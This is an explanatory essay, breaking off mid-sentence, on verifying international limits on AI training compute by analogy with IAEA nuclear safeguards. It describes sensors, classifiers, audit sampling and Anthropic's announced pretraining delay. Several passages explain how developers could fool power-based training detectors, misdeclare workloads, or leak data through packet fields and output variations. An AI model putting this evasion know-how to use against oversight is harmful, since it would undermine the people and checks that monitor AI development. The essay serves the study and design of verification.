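100,000 × 10^15 × 0.05 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

If the accounts are based on 35% utilisation and the chips achieve 40%, the developer could do a full 10^26 run and more than half of another without the accounts showing it. To reduce the uncertainty to half a run, the checker would have to know utilisation to within about 1.6 percentage points.

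If 10^26 FLOP is treated as a significant quantity, this uncertainty covers fewer significant quantities than in the plutonium example, where a far smaller relative error covered ten. The advantage disappears as data centres grow. With a million H100-equivalents, the same five-point error covers sixteen runs. Monthly accounts have the same limitation as in the plutonium plant. At the smaller data centre, they cut each month's uncertainty to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but an error in utilisation probably comes from the same software or faulty assumption every month, so it adds up over the year.

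Maximum speed also complicates the accounts because it varies with the number format. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists the rates for Nvidia's A100, an older chip: 19.5 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. The H100's rate of 10^15 is for 16-bit numbers, and using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles it. A developer that declared 16-bit work but trained with 8-bit numbers could therefore do up to twice the declared work in the same chip-hours. The accounts need to record the number format as well as the model of chip.

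Cloud companies already hold much of the necessary data. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they calculate each customer's compute with the same multiplication, using billing records and logs of which chips each customer had, plus measured utilisation or power where available. A customer could still split its work among several providers so that none saw the total, so the proposal includes a platform for providers to share information. This would do for rented chips roughly what the IAEA does when it matches one plant's shipments with another's receipts.

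Compute accounting needs a different standard of timeliness from nuclear accounting. Physics and chemistry set a minimum time for making a bomb from a given material, which changes little from year to year. The time needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run falls as a developer buys more chips, from 29 days with 100,000 H100s to less than three with a million. Under the nuclear schedule, the report of an inventory change on the first day of a month may reach the IAEA two months later. A compute inspectorate on that schedule would often learn about a run after it had finished, so the largest data centres would probably need to report daily.

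### Hours that nobody can measure again

The nuclear system can recover from gaps in its records. If a camera fails for a week or an operator loses a logbook, the uranium is still in the building and inspectors can weigh it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the IAEA responds to some unclear findings by taking the physical inventory again, which is slow and expensive.

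Inspectors cannot measure an hour of computing after it ends, because the chips look the same whether they trained a model, answered questions or stood idle. A finished model may exist somewhere, but a developer can copy it to a few disks and delete the original. Unused computing time also does not accumulate, whereas uranium that a plant leaves alone in March is still there in April. The compute ledger therefore has no closing stock that inspectors can use to correct its errors, and its accuracy depends entirely on records made at the time.

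Even small gaps in the records could hide a complete training run. A 10^26 run would take 29 days on 100,000 H100s, or 8% of the year, so records covering 92% of the year's chip-hours could miss it entirely. With a million chips, an unrecorded share of 0.8% would be enough.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they cannot reach the material. A reactor may run for 18 months without being opened, and the IAEA then relies on the seal it placed on the core at the previous check. Where material is hard to measure again, the IAEA normally uses two independent sealing or surveillance measures in case one fails. Compute meters would need at least that much duplication, because inspectors can check a reactor core when it is eventually opened but can never go back and measure past computing.

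A treaty could also give developers a reason to keep their meters working by counting every unrecorded chip-hour as training at the highest plausible utilisation. In a six-month pause on runs above 10^26 FLOP, a developer with 100,000 H100s has about 438 million chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, a forbidden run needs about 56 million, so the developer would have to account for at least 87% of its hours. The rule resembles Pelindaba's treatment of material that has gone to purposes unknown, because the checker would not have to prove what the missing hours were for.

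Electricity bills can fill some of the gaps. At about 700 watts per chip, a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s uses roughly 49 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. If the whole site used much less than that in a month, the run did not happen there that month. A high bill doesn't show that a training run took place, since a data centre running models for customers all day also uses a great deal of power.

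### Measuring compute from outside the chip

Of the inputs to AI development, computing hardware is the most practical to count. Baker and colleagues compare it with the alternatives in an appendix. AI chips are fairly specialised and fill large buildings, whereas training data and algorithms take up almost no space, researchers also do other work, and electricity and water have many other uses. Chips are therefore the nearest equivalent to plutonium, although a chip is a machine for doing the restricted work rather than an ingredient.

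The same report explains how sensors outside the chips could support compute accounting. According to the report, no simple measurement shows how fast a chip is computing, and utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. The report offers several workarounds.

The simplest is to count chip-hours. An electricity meter on the supply to each server can show when its chips were active, and chip-hours are already the unit in which cloud companies bill. The checker then converts the declared work into the chip-hours it should have taken:

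explained chip-hours = declared FLOP ÷ (maximum FLOP per hour × best plausible utilisation)

The assumed utilisation has to be high, or a developer with unusually efficient software could finish its declared work early and secretly use the spare hours. But a high figure makes honest developers look as if they are hiding work. Meta reported using about 30.8 million H100-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At an assumed 40% utilisation, the declared work accounts for 26.4 million of those hours. At 50% it accounts for only 21.1 million, and the remaining hours would be enough for about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which on paper is enough to train a second, hidden model above the European threshold.

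To avoid such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation that developers achieve in practice instead of a theoretical maximum, and perhaps helping slower developers to reach it. That seems workable for ordinary training, where around 50% utilisation is already common. It would be harder for new kinds of work, such as reinforcement learning with long pauses between steps, because there is less experience to show what counts as good utilisation.

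Another method estimates the number of operations from electrical power. A sensor records the power each chip draws, and the checker multiplies this by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy, then adds up the results over time. This is difficult because the chip's efficiency keeps changing. Moving numbers to and from memory uses energy without adding any operations, and a faster clock raises power use more steeply than speed. The time of day also has an effect. When Meta trained Llama 3, it saw throughput vary by 1–2% over the day.

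A power sensor would also register calculations that are repeated to save memory. The standard estimate leaves these out, so an honest declaration could look incomplete. Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty could set an allowed ratio of operations performed to operations declared and require developers to stay within it. Models don't repeat calculations this way by default when answering users' questions, so the power method works better for checking that use than for checking training.

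Because efficiency depends on the task, one power reading may fit several amounts of computing, and a developer could exploit this. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers. For the same power, one can do 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and the other can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer runs each server on its faster task but claims that each ran its slower one. The power readings match the claim, and the developer can show 100 operations of each task while hiding the other 200 operations. A checker could reject declarations that divide the work so inefficiently, but would need to know well how each type of chip performs on each task.

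A third method compares a chip's pattern of power use with the pattern its declared work should produce, which means identifying the workload as well as measuring its size.

All of these methods assume that the declared work is accurate, but a developer could inflate it by listing the same job twice or submitting a program full of calculations it never ran. Nuclear operators can similarly conceal material by overstating shipments or waste, so the IAEA takes its own measurements. The equivalent for compute is to search for duplicates and rerun parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.

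Where to place the meters is a trade-off between cost and accuracy. A few standard meters can record a whole data centre's consumption, but the checker has to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Sensors on each chip are more accurate, but a data centre would need thousands of them, and fitting them might require changes to the servers. In either case, inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and the devices would need tamper-evident packaging. Baker and colleagues borrow the IAEA's arrangement for reading the devices, in which inspectors examine the logs on site while the owner watches.

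### Prototypes since July 2025

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and good models of utilisation among the unsolved problems. Researchers have made the most progress on sensors.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They used a Rogowski probe, a coil that fits around a cable and senses changes in the current, to record 930 five-second traces at ten million readings a second. From these traces, their software distinguished training from other workloads with 97% accuracy, even on previously unseen models.

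The experiment also gives an idea of how much data continuous records would produce. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the useful signal from AI work lies below about 20 kilohertz, so roughly 40,000 readings a second should capture it. At two bytes per reading, 100,000 chips would produce nearly 700 terabytes a day. Recording one average power value per chip per second would produce only about 17 gigabytes a day. It would probably be sensible to keep the averages for years and the detailed traces for a few days, or for randomly chosen chips.

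*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) comes closer to accounting by checking the current against the workload the operator declared. It also used an H200, with current-sensing equipment from Amodo Design, so the basic instrument already exists. But both experiments involved a single chip, and a large training run links tens of thousands. In a real data centre, sensors would have to work for years in a building owned by the inspected party.

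Measuring the amount of computing is less advanced than recognising its type. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines how far power measurements can limit hidden computing. A treaty would need a figure for the most compute a developer could have hidden, to match the limits of accuracy in the IAEA's conclusions. The paper also points out that Nvidia states an accuracy of 5% for the built-in power meters of some much older chips but gives no figure for the A100's energy counter. An inspector who relied on that counter could report a total but not its margin of error.

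Software measurements would be cheaper than new sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested a classifier on 93 training workloads, 59 of them deliberately disguised, and 59 workloads of other kinds. However, the chip's owner could falsify the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks instead for signs of activity in a chip's timing and memory behaviour, which remain visible even if neither the chip's own software nor the computer around it can be trusted. These signs correlate with real computing, but they don't give a utilisation figure accurate to one or two percentage points.

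Chip counts depend much less on new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, while most of the other methods in the paper needed years of research. A limit on how many chips a developer may own would therefore be much easier to verify than a limit on training, since inspectors would not need to measure how much the chips were used. Developers would probably resist it more strongly, because it would also restrict the chips that serve customers.

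## Checking what a computation was

Inspectors who know how many chips a developer has, and roughly how much the chips computed, still don't know what the computing was for. The ban on nuclear weapons research in Article 3 of the Treaty of Pelindaba raises a similar problem, because such research can advance far without the nuclear material that safeguards track.

### A ban on research

A team designing a bomb might run computer simulations, test conventional explosives or practise on metals that stand in for uranium. IAEA inspectors could account for the nuclear material at every reactor in the country and learn nothing about this work. The only other ways to find out about it are the government's own annual report or an inquiry once somebody becomes suspicious.

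The IAEA's investigation of Iran illustrates what such an inquiry involves. The agency used documents, interviews, purchasing records and site visits. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that this work had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies. The finding came twelve years after most of the work had stopped.

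People can carry out a restricted training run, like bomb research, with equipment they are allowed to own, but the training run is easier to observe. A physicist's calculation may need one computer, whereas a run of 10^26 FLOP typically occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips draw power and exchange data throughout. Inspectors have to record the power use and data traffic as they happen, or make the developer keep records that somebody else can test.

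### Why the total is not enough

Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s has promised not to start any training run above 10^26 FLOP for six months. At 40% utilisation, its chips perform about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Inspectors confirm this total exactly, and the developer declares that it used all of this compute to answer customers' questions. The total would be the same if the developer had used a sixth of the compute for a forbidden run and exaggerated the number of questions.

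Inspectors would not know the total exactly either, because the operator can change how much energy each operation takes. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* gives the most hidden computing that a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. On Nvidia's A100 the worst case is 1.16, which can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. The figure falls to 0.059 if inspectors can re-run the declared work and the operator accepts several other restrictions. If that lower figure also held for 100,000 H100s, the developer could hide up to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, just under the limit. Power readings are therefore useful for checking a pause mainly when inspectors can also test what the declared work was.

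"Training" is also hard to define. Suppose a developer using reinforcement learning trains on one in ten of the model's attempts. The model then generates ten tokens for every one used in training. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes another 6, so generation accounts for about 77% of the compute. Generation is the same operation as answering a customer, so a sensor that labels it "model use" is correct, even though it is part of the training process.

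Artificial training data raises the same difficulty over a longer period. One data centre may generate a trillion tokens of text that another uses months later to train a different model. Large-scale use of a finished model can also improve results without any training, for example when the model reasons at length or runs experiments for its developer. A treaty can count generated text towards a training run, as the European rules do, but inspectors would need the developer's records to trace where the text went, because a sensor on the chip cannot show this.

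Scher and Thiergart reject numerical precision as a test for telling training from use, because developers have trained large models with the 8-bit numbers sometimes associated with use. Changes in the chip's memory may be a better sign, since training keeps rewriting the model's parameters and ordinary use leaves them alone. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a method based on this would take up to three years to develop.

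### Classifying work by its power draw

A classifier is a program, built from many labelled examples, that assigns recordings to categories. Here it takes measurements of a chip's power or network traffic and returns a label such as "training", usually with a probability. Gargiulo and Kulp achieved 97% accuracy on a single H200, largely because the chip's current drops in a recognisable way when it updates the model's parameters, a step limited by memory speed. This update doesn't happen when the model is answering questions.

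Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to fool their own detector, using 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When they tested it on a disguise that was new to it, it caught at least 99% of the training in three cases and 48–88% in the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the parameter update raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so even a successful one would require more time or hardware.

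Readings from the chip's own sensors give similar results. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* was 98.2% accurate across nine types of Nvidia chip, but only 43–87% accurate on the hardest cases of disguised work. It also mislabelled about 3% of other work as training, which could mean 3,000 false flags at any moment in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Because a flag on one chip is weak evidence, inspectors would do better to look for a large jump in the number of flags. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would produce tens of thousands at once.

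Network traffic can provide another signal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs by combining power with network and memory use. But those results come from settings where nobody was trying to hide anything.

Very large training runs should also produce a visible rhythm at a building's electricity meter. About once a second, thousands of chips compute together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Answering customers produces no steady rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows the training rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five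 minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The best disguise found hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. The program still detected 87% of these runs within a day, but longer monitoring would have detected almost none of the rest. In a small experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more compute to produce an equally good model. If the same held at full scale, a disguised run of 10^26 FLOP would achieve about as much as an undisguised run of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the meter would limit secret training even where it failed to detect it.

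These results come from simulated power data, because Kimpson and colleagues had no access to measurements from a real data centre. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the model or give the run's total compute.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Inspectors can avoid defining training by checking whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. They record the current the chip draws during each permitted kind of work and fit a statistical model to the recordings. They then use separate recordings of permitted work to decide how large a departure from the model counts as unusual. A monitor then examines the current in five-second stretches and sounds an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches look unusual.

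*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports a test of this method on one H200 with a very small language model. The monitor was not given any examples of training to learn from. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so here too inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. The rate on busy chips is uncertain, because the chip was busy for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours.

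The initial recordings are the weak point, because if the operator trains a model while inspectors are making them, the monitor will classify training as normal and fail to flag it. Inspectors therefore need to control what runs during the recordings. They should also repeat the recordings on different days, since a monitor based on a few minutes from a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. They should occasionally run a known training job to check that the monitor still flags it.

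An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, so an unlisted weather simulation would trigger it too. IAEA inspectors likewise treat an anomaly as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a breach. The method would probably suit a data centre that serves a few finished models. It would be much harder to use in a research centre, where staff start new kinds of experiment every day and inspectors would have to record each one.

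### Re-running samples of the training records

Inspectors need access to training records to find out which model a computation produced. The main proposal comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023).

In Shavit's design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model parameters in its memory. Inspectors see only the copy's hash, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The developer also keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

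Inspectors choose chips at random, and the developer has to match each hash from those chips to a training transcript. The two sides then re-run parts of the transcript to check that the training it describes would have produced the hashed parameters. If no transcript matches a hash, the chip took part in a run that the developer can't explain. The system thus rules out a forbidden run partly by accounting for all the permitted ones.

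The design needs security features that many chips lacked when Shavit wrote, and Shavit presented it as a set of research problems, not a finished system. More recent work has tested the re-running part on ordinary chips. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer divides a run into segments and records hashes of the intermediate models in a shared ledger. A random number generated after this step then determines which segments to check, so the developer cannot know in advance which segments to report honestly and which to invent. The checker restores the model at the start of each selected segment, repeats the recorded steps on the recorded data and compares the result with the developer's.

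Re-running a computation can give a slightly different answer even if the original report was honest, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers. A checker can allow a small difference, as *SciCheck* does, but may then also accept a slightly false report. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) avoided this problem by fixing the order of the calculations and saving everything that affected the next step, including the state of the random-number generator. It exactly reproduced all 2,100 training steps it re-ran, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its audits also rejected both false reports and skipped updates.

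Xia and colleagues worked with fine-tuning that changed only a small set of added parameters, and their auditor could see the model. The largest training runs change every parameter across thousands of chips, and developers would probably not let a foreign inspector see the resulting model. The experiment is good evidence that exact re-running is possible on a small scale, but weaker evidence that it would work for the runs a treaty would cover.

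### How many checks are enough

Inspectors need to re-run only a small part of the work. If a share p of the recorded segments is false and they check k segments at random, the chance that they find at least one false segment is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for records of network traffic, and it applies equally to training records. If 2% of segments are false, each check has a 98% chance of missing them. The chance that 150 checks all miss is 0.98^150, or about 4.8%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. The formula doesn't include the total number of segments, so a longer record needs no extra checks if the false share is the same.

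For the developer with 100,000 H100s, a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 16% of six months' compute. If the records describe all the compute in equal segments and the developer has disguised the run as something else, checking 18 segments gives a 95% chance of detecting it. With a million H100s, the same run is only 1.6% of the compute, and inspectors need to check about 190 segments for the same chance. Very small falsehoods are much harder to find. If one segment in a thousand is false, inspectors who check 150 segments have only a 14% chance of finding one.

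The result assumes that the developer fixes the records before a draw it cannot predict or influence, and that every check of a false segment exposes it. If a check exposes a false segment only half the time, the effective share of false segments falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of detection with 150 checks drops to 78%. The result also assumes that honest segments pass. If 1% of them fail because of rounding or faulty chips, inspectors can expect one or two false accusations in every 150 checks.

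The formula also assumes a large number of segments. With 1,000 segments of which 20 are false, 150 checks without repeats have a slightly higher chance of finding at least one false segment, about 96%. Most importantly, the formula assumes that the records cover all the work. A random draw cannot select a run that the developer left out, so inspectors also have to compare the records with the chip-hours.

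Re-running parts of training could take a lot of computation and storage for the largest models. Meta trained the biggest version of Llama 3.1 mostly in steps of 16 million tokens, and each step took about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation can repeat one step in about 97 seconds, or 150 steps in four hours. But for any single step to be checkable, the developer would need to save the model's complete state after every step, which is roughly 6 terabytes each time for about a million steps. If the developer saved the state every hundred steps, the storage would shrink to around 60 petabytes, but re-running 150 whole segments would take the same thousand chips 17 days. It would help to draw the segments at regular intervals during training and let the developer delete the others, as *SciCheck* does.

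Inspectors can sometimes save time by checking suspicious segments first. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by unusual changes in the developer's reports and mixed targeted checks with random ones. This reduced the audit time by 49% and 67% for two types of false learning rate. But when the developer had skipped updates and the reports looked normal, the audit took 38% longer than a purely random one. A developer that expects targeted checks will try to make its reports look normal, so random checks seem the safer basis for a treaty.

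### Recording what passes through the cables

Thousands of chips can train one model only if they keep exchanging results, and inspectors could record this traffic with network taps, which are devices that copy the data on a cable. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, both sides vet the taps, and a trusted computer checks whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work. Operators could add taps to existing data centres, although the most thorough versions would need new hardware next to the chips. Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem how to prove from such data that a cluster ran only the claimed workload.

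A simpler option is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate, so that large training runs become impractical. This is becoming less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. Ansari mentions one run in which the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre. All of it passes through a gateway, which hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The developer stores the data and gets a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so it can check that no secrets leave with the hashes. The gateway also overwrites spare fields in the data packets and evens out their timing, since both could carry hidden messages. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the developer sends the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there repeat the calculation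 to check whether the declared model gives the same output.

This method checks only the results that leave the building, so a secret training run could still take place inside. The developer would have trouble using the new model, because its answers to customers would not match those of any declared model. That is a strong deterrent under a permanent limit but a weaker one under a six-month pause, because the developer could keep the finished model in the building until the pause ended.

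Small unexplained variations in a model's answers could also carry information out. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a terabyte this way in under three days. Exact re-running would prevent most of this leakage. The researchers had not built the gateway when they published the design in June 2026, but they expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

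### Security features on the chip

The chip itself could provide the most detailed evidence. When it starts, it checks that its firmware has a valid digital signature. It then logs the programs and operations it runs and signs the log with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Inspectors receive the log and verify the signature. Parts of this system already exist in the H100, which has secure boot, signed reports and counters for operations and data transfers.

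Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from each other and to help programmers find faults. According to Ansari, they don't protect the chip against an owner who attacks it physically, and the systems for keeping a workload confidential did not yet cover many chips working together. Baker and colleagues add that a government may not trust chips from a supplier in a rival country.

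Ansari argues that the chips only need to meet the standard of an IAEA seal, which shows tampering without preventing it. A well-equipped state laboratory could probably break into a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be far too slow. A more serious danger is that a government could plant a weakness at the factory, because that would affect every chip in the production run.

### Which methods are ready

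In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 methods of controlling AI hardware by how close they were to use, and assessed which ones a multilateral treaty would need. The table gives the main examples.

| Readiness | Examples | Part of the core of a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; classifying the work of cooperative operators; coarse power monitoring; on-site inspection | On-site inspection |
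| Near-term | Classification that withstands evasion; chip registries; software checks of a chip's location; controls on chipmaking equipment | Controls on chipmaking equipment, partly in place |
| Needs research | Meters on chips; re-running of training records; tamper-proof monitoring processors; off-switches on chips | All four |
| Speculative | Cryptographic approval of a training run by several governments | Useful mainly in a treaty |

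Most of the methods that suit a treaty are therefore the least developed. The exception is on-site inspection, which the zone treaties also rely on when the accounts leave doubts. Ansari cites estimates that meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Negotiators who want to check a limit or a pause before the 2030s would have to use existing chips.

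Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion, and that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Since June 2026, researchers have begun to fill both gaps, and Xia and colleagues have demonstrated exact re-running. A trial in a working data centre with a cooperative operator would probably be more useful now than another simulation or single-chip experiment.

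### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve its models' security and alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff would move to projects including alignment. Anthropic's current models remain available, and its smaller-scale research continues.

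Nobody outside Anthropic has a right to check this pause. Outsiders can currently confirm that Amodei announced it and can later see when a new model comes out. Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity from Amazon and Google, which know how many chips it uses and could probably tell whether one job had occupied a very large cluster in December. But both have invested in Anthropic, so a rival might want better evidence than their word.

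If inspectors had installed power monitors in October, the monitors would have detected training throughout the delay, because smaller-scale research includes training. A detector that separates training from other work would therefore be of little use here. It would also need new recordings, since the power experiments used Nvidia chips and Anthropic also trains on chips designed by Google and Amazon. Inspectors would need to know the size of each run. With a list of runs, complete chip-hour records and a random sample of re-run segments, they could confirm with reasonable confidence that no run between two dates had exceeded a certain number of FLOP.

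Anthropic would first have to choose that number. The announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), refers to "our next model" and gives no compute figure. In six weeks, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so research that is small by Anthropic's standards could include a run above the Californian threshold without contradicting the announcement.

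Other parts of the announcement concern plans and motives, which no sensor can measure. Power readings could not show that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November, or that no incident caused the delay. Whether a run belongs to the next model also depends partly on intention. Testing that model's settings, or having a current model write text to train it, could count as preparation or as ordinary research. Inspectors would need planning documents and interviews to settle such questions, as the IAEA did in Iran.

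Nobody can now measure what Anthropic's chips did in November. The company could still show its training logs to an auditor, but the auditor would have trouble ruling out edits. For the rest of the delay, Anthropic could send a hash of its run records to an outside organisation every week. This would cost very little and reveal nothing about its models, and the auditor could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed the records afterwards. The auditor would still need the cloud providers' chip-hour figures to check that no run was missing.

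## Checking that nothing was left out

Re-running samples can test whether Anthropic's list of training runs is correct, but not whether it is complete. Completeness is harder to check because inspectors have no particular object to examine. They can weigh a drum to confirm that it holds the declared 40 kg of uranium, but no instrument can rule out an undeclared drum in another town.

Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct. Discoveries in Iraq led it to check whether they were also complete, and it first did so thoroughly in South Africa, which is now a party to the Treaty of Pelindaba.

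### Iraq in 1991

In the early 1970s, Iraq accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel stores and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly developing several ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the research centre the inspectors visited.

In January 1991, on the third night of its bombing campaign against Iraq, a coalition led by the United States hit a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim that was also a major producer of yellowcake, or concentrated uranium ore. Kelley (2023), who took part in the weapons inspections in Iraq, South Africa and Libya, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the United States knew about the yellowcake production but the IAEA did not.

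After the war the UN Security Council forced Iraq to admit inspectors to any site and let them question anyone. A voluntary treaty is unlikely to include those terms, so the gaps in the ordinary safeguards agreement are more instructive. Under the IAEA's 1972 model, full accounting starts only after uranium has passed the yellowcake stage, so even an honest government could leave a stock like Al Qaim's out of its opening inventory. Routine inspectors also had to keep to agreed points in declared plants, which gave them little chance of finding an undeclared one.

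### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's main remedy was the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives it more information and access so it can look for undeclared activity. The agency approved the model text in 1997. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from PNNL, an American government laboratory, traces the protocol's origins to Iraq, South Africa and North Korea.

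A state with an Additional Protocol has to describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, waste, and research that involves no nuclear material. It must also list the workshops that make specialised nuclear equipment and, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, report exports of that equipment. The IAEA can then compare the declarations with one another. If a country makes parts for enrichment machines but declares no enrichment plant and no exports, it would have to explain what the parts are for.

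Inspectors can also visit more places. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They may wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which can reveal enriched uranium long after someone has removed most of it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the purpose as assurance about declared and possible undeclared activities.

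The treaties of Tlatelolco, Rarotonga and Pelindaba are all older than the model text, and none of them requires an Additional Protocol. The Central Asian zone treaty of 2006 does, and all five of its members have one. Elsewhere adoption is uneven. On the list in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), protocols were in force at the end of 2024 in:

- 20 of the 33 Tlatelolco states;
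- 4 of the 13 Rarotonga states (Australia, Fiji, New Zealand and Vanuatu);
- 44 of Africa's 54 states, not all of which are parties to Pelindaba.

For comparison, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 137 of the world's 188 non-nuclear-armed states, or 73%. The low Pacific figure matters little because the missing states are small islands without nuclear plants. The Latin American gap is more serious because the missing states include Argentina and Brazil, the only countries in that zone with enrichment technology. Brazil objects to turning a voluntary measure into a standard, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, whereas South Africa wants every state to adopt it.

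An AI treaty that made its search powers optional would risk the same result, with the largest owners of chips declining to accept them. Putting those powers in the treaty's main text, as the Central Asian states did, would be safer.

### South Africa's bombs and its opening inventory

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for mining. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the prime minister turned the work towards a weapon in 1974. Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, put the official change at about 1977.

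The uranium came from a pilot enrichment plant beside the Pelindaba research centre near Pretoria. The plant produced highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, with a break of almost two years after an accident. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) estimates the total at about 990 kg, of which the weapons programme received 478 kg. The exact size of the declared stock is still secret (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019).

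South Africa completed its first bomb in November 1979, a second in December 1982 and four more between 1987 and 1989. It had also made the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. Albright estimated that the seven cores together held 385 kg of uranium.

South Africa's government decided in November 1989 to end its nuclear weapons programme, and on 26 February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs destroyed. Staff began taking them apart in July 1990, melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. The last of it arrived during the night of 5 September 1991. South Africa had joined the NPT on 10 July, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September, ten days after the last delivery.

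On 30 October 1991 South Africa gave the IAEA its opening inventory. It included the uranium from the bombs, but the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out that it did not mention a weapons programme. Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to mention one, because the NPT's obligations apply only from the day a state joins.

De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. He had ordered the destruction of its documents a week earlier, and officials finished destroying them on 23 March. Two IAEA inspectors who happened to be in the country visited the main weapons sites on 25 March.

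### How the IAEA tested the inventory

The IAEA had started looking for omissions well before the disclosure. In September 1991 its member states asked it to verify that South Africa's list was complete, and it appointed a team of senior safeguards staff. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), ordinary inspectors measured the declared material to confirm the stated amounts, while the team reconstructed the plants' past output to see whether there should have been more.

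South Africa first offered the pilot plant's operating records. The team considered these insufficient and also obtained the accounting records of both enrichment plants, records of past imports, the losses calculated for financial audits, and figures for the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of the records the team obtained went back to the mid-1970s.

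An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, so its output should match its input:

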